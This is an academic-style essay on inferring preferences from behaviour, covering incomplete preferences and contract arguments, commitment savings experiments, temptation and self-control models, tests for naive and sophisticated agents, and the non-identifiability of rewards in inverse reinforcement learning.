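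Under these assumptions, Petersen proves that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, an agent that picks a permissible plan and reconsiders at every step can reach all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start, and no others. This also holds when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that works backwards from its last possible choices doesn't need that restriction. But Petersen also shows that without the additional tie-breaking condition, working backwards can leave an agent worse off than necessary.

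The guarantee is weaker for an agent that doesn't foresee every possibility. It may turn down a branch that turns out to contain something better than anything it can still reach. An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake.

### The case for signing a contract

Wentworth later changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop an objection by Nate Soares, who argued that the members of a veto committee could all do better by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Their example has John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

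| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more than either. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose half their evenings start with mushroom and an offer of anchovy, and the other half start with anchovy and an offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If both drop their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. In effect, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and each of them gains an average of half a point per evening.

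The bargain needs adjusting if one kind of evening is more common. If three quarters of the evenings start with anchovy, dropping both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because David gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David allows the switch from anchovy to pepperoni only one time in three, they still eat anchovy on three quarters of their evenings, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the rest. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

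Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no three options are related in this way, a lack of preference works just like indifference. We can then group the options so that the agent has no preferences within any group, rank the groups, and number them in order. Those numbers are a utility function. So an agent with such missing preferences has a reason to fill them in, and once it has, it maximises utility.

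They present this as an intuitive sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David consider only the current trade when they use their vetoes, but look far ahead when they sign the contract. The two men also have to agree on how likely each offer is. And if some trade will never be offered, they gain nothing by settling their preference about it.

### Does a far-sighted agent need the contract?

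Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the incomplete preferences. An agent can instead reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers. If this agent holds mushroom and knows that it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it makes the first trade even though it doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom, and so gets the benefit of the contract without signing one.

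An agent that can't see the second trade coming does lose out, but Thornley points out that it doesn't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might want to change them on its behalf. Even so, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. An agent that can't tell which situation it is in, and chooses A with probability p, goes wrong with probability

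0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always B, achieves nothing.

Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because real agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and choose between lotteries by the same rule. Whether that avoids all waste depends on which lotteries the agent must prefer. Suppose trading A for B gives the agent some chance of A+, which is better than A, and otherwise leaves it with B, which it can't compare with A. The trade can't leave it with anything worse than A, and one commenter thought that an agent that kept A would be wasting an opportunity. Thornley disagreed, because always preferring such lotteries leads to circular preferences.

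The contract argument therefore doesn't show that every agent that avoids waste must have complete preferences. It is stronger for an agent that looks only one step ahead while a far-sighted process, such as training, shapes its preferences. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no particular reason to keep those gaps.

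Petersen argues that repeated choices fill none of the gaps in an agent's preferences if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the agent may have to stick with B over A because it once turned down A+, even though it still can't compare A and B. But this can't happen for every gap. Petersen divides the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. These bounds cover choices without chance events, and the argument is partly conceptual for agents that know what lies ahead.

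In comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent fills the gaps in its preferences at the outset. It picks a plan, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. Wentworth is right that the agent's behaviour within a single run looks like a complete ranking, but the gaps can show up only if we see how the same agent chooses in other runs.

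### Telling a gap from a tie and from a switching cost

An observer who sees an agent trade A+ for B and then refuse A learns little about its preferences. The agent may have a gap and a rule against taking anything worse than what it turned down, or it may prefer B to A+ and A+ to A. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley offered a longer sequence as evidence of incomplete preferences: an agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then declines B+. Another commenter replied that an agent that likes A best could do the same, since it need not take the shortest route to what it wants.

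Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish gaps from ties. If an agent shows no preference between A and B, we improve one of them slightly and ask again. The improvement decides the choice if A and B were tied, but the agent may still have no preference if they were unranked. We should also try improving the other option, in case A and B were nearly tied and the first improvement left them close.

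A switching cost can look like a gap in this test, because it also makes an agent turn down slightly better offers in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell mention a mild version, in which an indifferent agent wants a small payment before it will trade. Raising the payment until the agent switches doesn't by itself distinguish a switching cost from a gap. Suppose an agent has two criteria and no rate of exchange between them. It scores A at (6,2) and B at (2,6), and each unit of payment adds one to both scores. It will give up A for B only if the payment is at least 4. An agent that values A and B equally but loses 4 whenever it makes an exchange has the same threshold.

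The two agents do differ if we also vary what they start with and what they are offered.

| Starting point and offer | Tie, no switching cost | Gap | Tie, switching cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A, offered B plus 1 | Switches | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Has A, offered B plus 5 | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Has A, offered A plus 1 in exchange | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Has nothing, offered A plus 1 or B | Takes A plus 1 | May take either | Takes A plus 1 |

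The last row gives the clearest comparison because an agent that starts with nothing has nothing to switch from, so a switching cost can't affect its choice. The third row is less reliable because the cost may arise only between different kinds of option. For example, someone who changes to a new computer program may have to learn how it works. Some gaps may also be so wide that no payment closes them. The employees who behaved as if changing insurance plans cost them around $2,000 could in principle have had a gap between plans.

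Random choice can also be mistaken for a gap. An agent with a complete ranking that changes with its mood might always take A+ over A but choose A+ over B only half the time, so it would pass the small-improvement test for a gap without having one. It could also reproduce the path dependence. An agent that gave up A+ for B was probably in a mood to like B and would refuse to trade it for A, while one that was handed B at the start might be in any mood and so might accept. Chen and Risen found the same problem in experiments on choice and liking, where a choice reveals a preference that was already there.

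With a software agent, we could remove this problem by writing the history ourselves. We would give B to two copies of the agent. One copy's record would show that it had turned down A+ to get B, and the other's that it had turned down A−, an option slightly worse than A. Then we would offer both copies A. An agent that never takes anything worse than what it turned down should refuse A after the first record but not necessarily after the second. An agent whose choices depend only on its mood should accept equally often in both cases, because we assigned the records at random. An agent that favours whatever it seems to have chosen before, as Gemma did with its visible answers, should also accept equally often, because both records show it choosing B.

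### What trained agents have shown so far

Thornley and co-authors trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to have no preference about how long they run before being shut down. They gave each agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevented it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random.

Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random, so for these agents the small-improvement test is whether they keep choosing at random when one length offers slightly more of what they pursue. The training is meant to make them do this. But an ordinary reward maximiser would also vary its choices under this training, because doing so earns more over a series of runs. The agent can therefore have a gap between single runs even though a complete ranking of whole series explains its behaviour equally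 well. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so the experiments don't test whether they would refuse something worse than an option they had turned down.

The closest test for language models uses the same three options but looks for a circle of preferences rather than a gap. *Incoherent Values?* checks whether models prefer A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, and concludes that models are still some way from being fully coherent. A gap can look like a circle if each pair is tested only once. An agent that always takes A+ over A and picks at random in the other two comparisons will produce this circle a quarter of the time. Repeating each comparison would show whether the agent has three preferences that form a circle or one preference and two gaps.

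Asking a model what it prefers may not help much. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between candidate solutions to allocation and matching problems. They often said they were aiming for one property but picked a solution with a different one, and this mismatch was larger when the preferences given in the problem were incomplete or tied than when they were strict and complete. Because those preferences belonged to the problem, the result is not direct evidence about the models' own preferences. Still, experimenters would do better to offer a model slightly improved options and see which it takes than to rely on its description of what it prefers.

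## Savers who restrict their own future choices

In 2003, the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines offered some of its customers a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each customer chose a month or an amount as a goal and couldn't withdraw the money until they reached it, except in an emergency such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the bank didn't compensate customers for the restriction.

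Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the account in a randomised experiment with 1,777 current and former customers. About half were chosen to be offered the new account. A quarter got only a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the rest got no visit. Marketers made the offer to 710 people, and 202 (28.4%) accepted.

After twelve months, the group assigned to be offered the account had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than the group that got no visit, or about four fifths of the average balance before the experiment. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the 288-peso gap between the offer group and the people who got only encouragement could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the offer led more people to save. The share of people whose balance grew by more than 20% was 10 percentage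 points higher in the offer group than in the group that got no visit, and 6 points higher than in the group that got only encouragement.

Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos after a year. The restriction prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and only two customers set up automatic transfers. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some customers knew themselves well enough to open the account but didn't foresee that they wouldn't use it.

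### What accepting the restriction reveals

A saver's choice of account is better evidence of whether they were tempted to spend the money than a growing balance is. Someone with a single stable ranking judges a set of options by the best one in it, so removing options can't make the set better, and can make it worse if the person unexpectedly needs the money early. A customer who gives up access for no extra interest therefore probably expects that someone would otherwise spend the money in a way the customer doesn't want now.

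Before offering people a savings account that restricted withdrawals, Ashraf and colleagues asked them to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to accept the account, while the difference for men was small and could be due to chance. Some of these answers must be noise, since a fifth of people were inconsistent in the opposite direction, but inconsistency in that direction didn't predict who accepted.

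Customers may also want to keep the money away from their relatives. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* describes a follow-up in which married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances if they had been offered the account. The account may have protected these women's savings from their husbands. Accepting it shows that a customer wants the money out of reach, but not whether the customer is worried about their own spending or someone else's.

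### Naive, sophisticated and resolute savers

Suppose Maria has some money on Monday. Spending it at the market on Friday would be worth 200 to her, and keeping it until Christmas would be worth 300. She values anything that isn't immediate at 60% of its full worth. On Monday, she values the market at 120 and Christmas at 180, so she plans to save. On Friday, she still values Christmas at 180, but she now values the market at the full 200, so she would rather spend.

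Maria's plan changes even though she has learned nothing new, which economists call time inconsistency. Robert Strotz analysed the problem in 1955, and later work distinguishes naive agents, who wrongly expect to carry out their plans, from sophisticated agents, who foresee the change and plan around it. Odysseus was sophisticated in this sense when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

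The philosopher Edward McClennen added a third possibility, the resolute agent, which makes a plan and carries it out even though nothing binds it to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that such an agent may stick to its plan even when another action would better fit its current preferences.

Suppose that on Monday the bank offers, for a fee, to lock Maria's money away until Christmas. Without the lock, a sophisticated Maria expects to end up at the market, which is worth 120 to her on Monday. With the lock, she gets 180 minus the fee, so she will pay up to 60. If she is naive or resolute, she expects to save anyway and won't pay anything.

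| Maria is | Fee of 20 | Fee of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines, then spends | Declines, then spends |
| Sophisticated | Buys the lock | Declines, then spends |
| Resolute | Declines, then saves | Declines, then saves |
| Never tempted | Declines, then saves | Declines, then saves |

If the lock costs 70, we can't infer which kind of agent Maria is from her declining it. Even if we also see what she does on Friday, we can't tell whether she failed to predict her spending or predicted it and found the lock too expensive. A free lock isn't much more informative, because a naive or resolute Maria would have no reason to refuse it unless she might need the money. A fee of 20 lets us distinguish the three kinds of agent, but we still can't tell a resolute saver from one who was never tempted.

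We could tell those two apart by comparing Friday's choice with and without a plan made on Monday. A resolute saver would go to the market if they had made no plan, while one who was never tempted would save either way. The resolute saver's choices are therefore path dependent. A lock removes options, so in the notation c(A,h) it changes A, whereas a resolution changes only h. With a software agent, an experimenter could delete the plan from its context and offer the same options again.

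A resolute agent's actions can be poor evidence of what it currently prefers. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it even if you don't. McClennen and David Gauthier think drinking is rational, because only someone who would go through with it can form the intention and get the money. Others find this very hard to believe. But if McClennen and Gauthier are right, an observer who sees a rational person drink the toxin shouldn't infer that the person likes being ill. Michael Bratman, who also defends sticking to plans, has more recently suggested that a plan may put rational pressure on people to change their preferences to match it. The action would then reveal a current preference,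 but one that the plan had produced.

Maria's change of mind might also be due to hunger rather than to how close Friday is. *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) discusses an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead, then unexpectedly got to choose again just before eating. Hungry workers picked unhealthy snacks more often, and workers changed their minds more often if they had been hungry at one choice and full at the other. Maria may have made her plan after a large breakfast and reached the market before lunch.

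Economists who explain a change of plan by a bias towards the present usually treat the earlier plan as the person's true preference, while those who explain it by a state such as hunger usually treat the later choice as the true one. Krügel and Uhl argue that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart, and that we needn't assume either preference is the real one. If preferences are dispositions to choose, Maria has both, because she is disposed to save when she chooses on Monday and to spend when she chooses on Friday.

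### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

A sophisticated saver pays for a lock because she expects to give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe an agent who may want the lock even if it expects to resist, because resisting takes effort. The agent first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later chooses something from that menu. The value of a menu A is

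U(A) = maxₓ [u(x) + v(x)] − maxᵧ v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u is how good an option is when there is nothing else to choose, and v is how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Its self-control cost is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option it chooses.

Let saving have u = 4 and v = 0, and let spending have u = 1 and v = 2.

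- Only saving: (4 + 0) − 0 = 4.
- Saving or spending: saving scores 4 and spending scores 3, so the agent saves. The menu is worth 4 − 2 = 2.
- Only spending: (1 + 2) − 2 = 1.

The next table compares this agent with two others who agree about how good saving and spending are.

| Menu | Never tempted | Resists at a cost | Expects to give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only saving | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saving or spending | 4 | 2 | 1 |
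| Only spending | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice when both are available | Saves | Saves | Spends |

The first two agents save whenever their menu allows it, so their bank records would be identical. Only their choice between menus shows that one of them is tempted.

With finer measurements of how much the agent values menus, we could tell how strong the temptation is. If v for spending rises from 2 to 2.5, the agent still saves, but the value of having both options falls from 2 to 1.5. Once v for spending goes above 3, the agent gives in, and having both options is worth 1, the same as having only the option to spend.

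This agent's preferences never change. It has preferences over menus as well as over the options on them, so it can want fewer options without disagreeing with its later self. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, state that in finite settings their model can reproduce all the behaviour that time-inconsistency models generate. We therefore can't conclude that someone's preferences changed just because they locked up money they would otherwise have spent. If their preferences stayed the same, the lock made them better off by removing the temptation, but if their preferences changed, it served the earlier preference at the expense of the later one.

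The formula assumes set betweenness, which means that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This excludes people who want to keep their options open because they don't know what they will feel like later. It also excludes people who would feel so guilty about giving in that they would rather have only the tempting option than have both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption is too strong even for behaviour that temptation explains. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, keep it but let resistance become harder at an increasing rate as the temptation grows.

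### A story that few people read

To find people who would pay to avoid a temptation they could resist, an observer has to know both which set of options they prefer and what they would do without the restriction. The observer usually sees only the preference, because a customer who locks up money never gets the chance to spend it.

Ashraf and colleagues could estimate the missing behaviour for a group, because the offer went to randomly chosen people. They calculated that people who would have accepted the account but never got the offer reduced their savings by 674 pesos on average. This suggests many of them would have given in, but the calculation relies on the same imprecise estimate of the effect on savings. It also assumes that the offer didn't affect people who turned it down.

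Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, observed both for the same people in a laboratory at New York University. The 120 participants had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for about 45 minutes. At five random moments, the computer prompted them for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. The temptation was a strange true story that another participant had written at the start of the session. Anyone who read it gave up the payment for one of the five answers.

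Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, or deciding during the task. Toussaert ignored a participant's ranking with probability one half and let them decide during the task, so some people who had asked for the restriction faced the temptation without it.

Forty-three participants (36%) ranked no access first, deciding for themselves second and certain access last, which is the ranking of someone who resists temptation with effort. Random rankings would have produced this order 8% of the time. When Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the participant would spend money or extra time on it, the share fell to 23%. Three participants (2.5%) ranked no access first and the other two menus equally, as someone who is sure to give in would.

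Resisting the story seemed to take effort for 43 people. Of the 27 of them who got to decide during the task whether to read it, only one did, compared with a quarter of the other participants who could decide.

The ranking alone wouldn't have identified people who always resist with effort, because people who sometimes give in can have the same ranking. In the savings example, an agent that finds resisting effortless but gives in with probability p values having both options at 4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p. If p is 2/3, this is 2, the same as for the agent that always resists with effort. Toussaert therefore also asked participants to guess whether someone with the same ranking as theirs would read the story. All but one of the 43 guessed no.

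These results are good evidence that most of the 43 didn't expect to give in often. They don't rule out a small worry about giving in, because a yes-or-no guess can't show one. If one person in 27 gives in and loses $2, avoiding that risk is worth about 7 cents, and these participants would pay only 14 cents on average to avoid having to decide. There is also some direct evidence that resisting took effort. 52% of people without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could decide. This difference was only marginally significant once Toussaert allowed for participants' preferences over menus.

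### Two banks and a missing option

Fees and menu rankings require an experiment designed to elicit them. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) study what we can infer from two-step choices when we observe what an agent does at each step but not its plans. In their model, the agent can rank the final outcomes differently at each step. A naive agent takes the first step of the plan it likes best. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would do after each possible first step, then takes the one with the best predicted outcome.

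One example can be read as a story about savings. In each of two weeks, a saver chooses a bank and later chooses whether to withdraw the money at Christmas, the start of school or the local fiesta. Each week, one of the banks doesn't allow withdrawals for the fiesta.

| Week | East Bank allows | West Bank allows | The saver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Christmas, school, fiesta | Christmas, school | West Bank, then Christmas |
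| 2 | Christmas, school | Christmas, school, fiesta | East Bank, then Christmas |

A naive saver couldn't have made these choices. Such a saver would have chosen West Bank in week 1 because a plan there seemed better than anything possible at East Bank, and East Bank in week 2 because a plan there seemed better than anything possible at West Bank. But both plans were available in both weeks, so each would have to be better than the other. The choices also rule out a resolute saver, who picks a first step in the same way and differs from a naive saver only in carrying out the plan.

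A sophisticated saver could easily have made the choices in the table. Suppose this saver would withdraw the money for the fiesta whenever the bank allowed it, but beforehand would rather keep it until Christmas. The saver would then have reason to choose the bank without fiesta withdrawals in both weeks. An agent that could resist spending the money on the fiesta, but only with effort, might make the same choices, so the table doesn't show whether the saver would have given in.

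Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this reasoning into a general test for naive agents. For any group of observations, we list the outcomes that were still possible after the agent's first steps, and the outcomes those steps gave up. The agent fails if everything on the first list is also on the second. A naive agent passes because its best plan in the whole group is on the first list, and it would never have given that plan up for something worse. In the table, the first list contains Christmas and school at each bank, and the saver gave up all four in one week or the other.

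The test for sophisticated agents uses later choices to predict what the agent would have done after a different first step. Suppose a saver once chose East Bank and then Christmas. If East Bank next offers the same dates, or only some of them but still Christmas, a sophisticated saver can predict that they would choose Christmas there again. If they go to West Bank this time, they must prefer the outcome there to Christmas at East Bank. The agent fails the test if these inferred preferences form a cycle.

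Suppose the saver always picks the bank that allows fiesta withdrawals, but waits until Christmas in week 1 and withdraws for school in week 2. By the reasoning above, a sophisticated saver would have to prefer Christmas at East Bank to school at West Bank in week 1, and the reverse in week 2. A naive saver need not have reversed preferences, because they could have planned to enjoy the fiesta each time and changed their mind later.

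Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that when the first step is different in every observation, an agent passes each test if and only if some pair of rankings explains its choices in the way the model requires. They also require the agent to have a single best option, which rules out an indifferent agent, since indifference would fit any data. An experimenter could check for indifference by repeating the weeks many times, since a saver with no preference between the banks would have no reason to keep choosing the one without fiesta withdrawals.

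The tests need several choices from different sets of options, so they suit experiments better than household surveys. Blow, Browning and Crawford had developed a test for survey data, in which each household makes a single series of purchases. It checks whether the purchases satisfy equations that would hold for a sophisticated consumer with Maria's kind of bias. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the equations are too easy to satisfy. With three periods, if prices fall over time and the first fall is proportionally larger than the second, a household passes the test no matter what positive amounts it consumes.

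## Inferring a reward from behaviour when the decision process is unknown

The tests for naive and sophisticated savers assume a particular way of turning preferences into choices, then check whether any preference ranking fits the observed choices. With an unfamiliar agent, the observer may know neither what the agent wants nor how it decides.

Researchers in machine learning face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the software learns to get a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. It helps when people can demonstrate a task but can't write down a score for doing it well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete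 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what may be the largest application so far. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like time, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Many rewards, even for a perfect planner

A policy gives the probability π(a|s) that an agent takes action a in state s. Suppose the observer knows the whole policy, knows where each action leads, and knows that the agent plans perfectly. The reward r is still not unique. Attach any number h(s) to each state and define

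r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might follow, and β is the discount factor. The agent now collects h when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so its best policy doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour alone can identify a reward only up to a term of this kind.

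Suppose a man can walk home from a park over a bridge or by a longer path, with no discounting. Under one reward function, he gets 10 for arriving home and nothing else. Under another, he gets 4 for stepping onto the bridge, 6 for walking home from it, −4 for turning back, and 10 for arriving by the longer path. Every route home adds up to 10 under both, so we can't tell from his walks which one he has. Now suppose a guard sends him back to the park whenever he steps onto the bridge. He takes the longer path if he cares only about arriving, but he can keep trying the bridge for ever if he gets 4 for each step onto it.

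Changing the environment can therefore reveal more about the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that an agent's behaviour in two environments is enough to identify its reward up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The proof assumes we know how the agent plans.

### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does not assume that the observer knows how the agent makes decisions. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

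At least three very different pairs produce any given policy, if the policy always picks the same action in the same state:

- a perfect maximiser, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a perfect minimiser, with the opposite reward, −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that ignores its reward and always returns this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.

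Any pair of reward and decision process can have both parts negated without changing the behaviour it predicts. For example, a person who pursues sensible goals with a few biases behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and is terrible at pursuing them. This is true in every environment, so observing the agent in more environments or rerunning it with an edited history doesn't help distinguish the two.

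The mistake could lead someone who tries to help the agent to harm it instead. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule that reward function out.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. But a program that already has the policy needs only a few more lines to write out any of the three pairs above. All three are therefore about as short as the shortest pair that fits.

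The pair we would consider correct is probably longer, because it has to separate the agent's goals from its mistakes. For people, it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that this pair is longer. Even if it isn't, simplicity can't distinguish it from its negative, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program.

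Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Judging the simplicity of the planner and the reward separately doesn't help either. The simplest reward is zero, which fits any behaviour if the planner ignores it, and a very simple planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward fits any behaviour if the reward is for following the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone.

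### An agent that repeats its last action

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B every day and always repeats its last choice. Many pairs explain this, including these four:

| Planner | Reward for repeating | Reward for switching | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises | 1 | 0 | Repetition |
| Maximises | 0 | −1 | To avoid the cost of switching |
| Minimises | 0 | 1 | Variety, which it never gets |
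| Ignores reward | Anything | Anything | Could be anything |

Someone who wanted to help this agent would protect its routine in the first case, make switching easier in the second, and push it to switch in the third.

As with shoppers, an observer who sees only choices between A and B can't tell a bonus for repeating from a penalty for switching. An option to do nothing would help if the observer knew it was worth 0 to the agent. An agent that values repetition would rather repeat than do nothing, while one that only dislikes switching would be indifferent between the two. Economists often make a similar assumption by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

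Offering the agent a payment of 2 to switch can't fully settle whether it values repetition or follows a fixed rule. If it refuses, it may always repeat, or it may value repetition at more than 2. If it switches, it doesn't always repeat, but it may either value repetition at less than 2 or follow a slightly longer rule, such as "repeat unless someone pays more than 1".

### Rewards that depend on the past

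The reward for repetition depends on what the agent did last. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a state can include the agent's entire history, so the reward can depend on everything it has done. Any behaviour then fits some reward, just as any behaviour fits a ranking that varies freely with history, because a fixed policy is optimal if the agent gets 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it. For example, an agent that chose A on prime-numbered days and B on all others would count as a perfect maximiser.

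The same is true of agents that choose partly at random. In the logit model used for shoppers, set the reward of each action to log π(a|s), the logarithm of its observed probability. The value of being in any state is then

log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s)) = log 1 = 0,

so the future is worth the same wherever the agent goes. Only the immediate rewards matter, and they reproduce the observed probabilities exactly.

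One way to avoid this would be to allow only rewards that depend on the current state and action. But Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this excludes some reasonable aims. (A Markovian reward is one that ignores everything before the current state.)

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding up the two gives the value of each plan on the first day:

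- always play: 1.00
- always work: 3.00
- play once, then always work: 3.20
- play twice, then always work: 3.18.

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats this calculation every morning, it reaches the same conclusion each time, so it never works and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

To carry out the best plan, the agent has to treat the second day differently from the first, even though it has the same options on both days. Pitis achieves this by multiplying the weight on each aim by that aim's discount factor after every step.

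| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works every day after that. It needs to remember just one extra number for each aim.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose an agent combines several aims, has consistent preferences between gambles, is indifferent between options that serve every aim equally well, and ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow. If the aims can have different discount rates, a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot always represent the agent's preferences. If the discount rates are equal, the agent needs no memory. The same applies to an agent that serves several people, such as a household robot working for a couple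 in which one partner is more patient.

The weights of the agent in the example depend only on how many days have passed, not on whether it has played, so if someone forced it to work on the first day, it would still work on the second. An agent following the rule "play until you have played once" would, if forced to work on the first day, play on the second. Left alone, both agents play once and then work for ever, so an observer has to change what happens on the first day to tell them apart.

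A perfect memory also has the drawback that the weights from the first day control everything that follows. Pitis suggests letting them fade, and works through a variant in which the agent gradually comes to value playing every ten days. The agent's behaviour in the first seven weeks depends mostly on how much of the old weights it keeps at each step. If it keeps none, its best course is to play for five days and then every tenth day. If it keeps 98%, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day.

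An observer who ignores the past will misread agents whose choices depend on their past choices. But the observer can still assume that the past affects current choices only through a few variables, such as a running total of past smoking that gives less weight to older smoking.

### Assuming a bias, or learning it

The most direct way to separate the planner from the reward is to assume a particular kind of planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that an agent may hold false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The agent may be naive or sophisticated about this discounting, and its choices are partly random. The paper's program considers a range of possible agents and calculates how probable each one is given the observed behaviour.

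In one example, an agent walks through a small town and eats at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that the agent prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. The model with time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the agent may give in to temptation when its route passes close to the donut shop.

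A probability of 0.59 leaves the question open, as it should after three meals. It also depends on the model defining a preference as the undiscounted total of a meal's immediate and later utility. Someone who thinks choices made in front of the donut shop are just as genuine would reject that definition. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks by an agent that had earlier seemed to prefer the café, and the participants rated explanations based on temptation highest. This shows that the model's assumptions are close to those people make about each other, but not that the assumptions are true.

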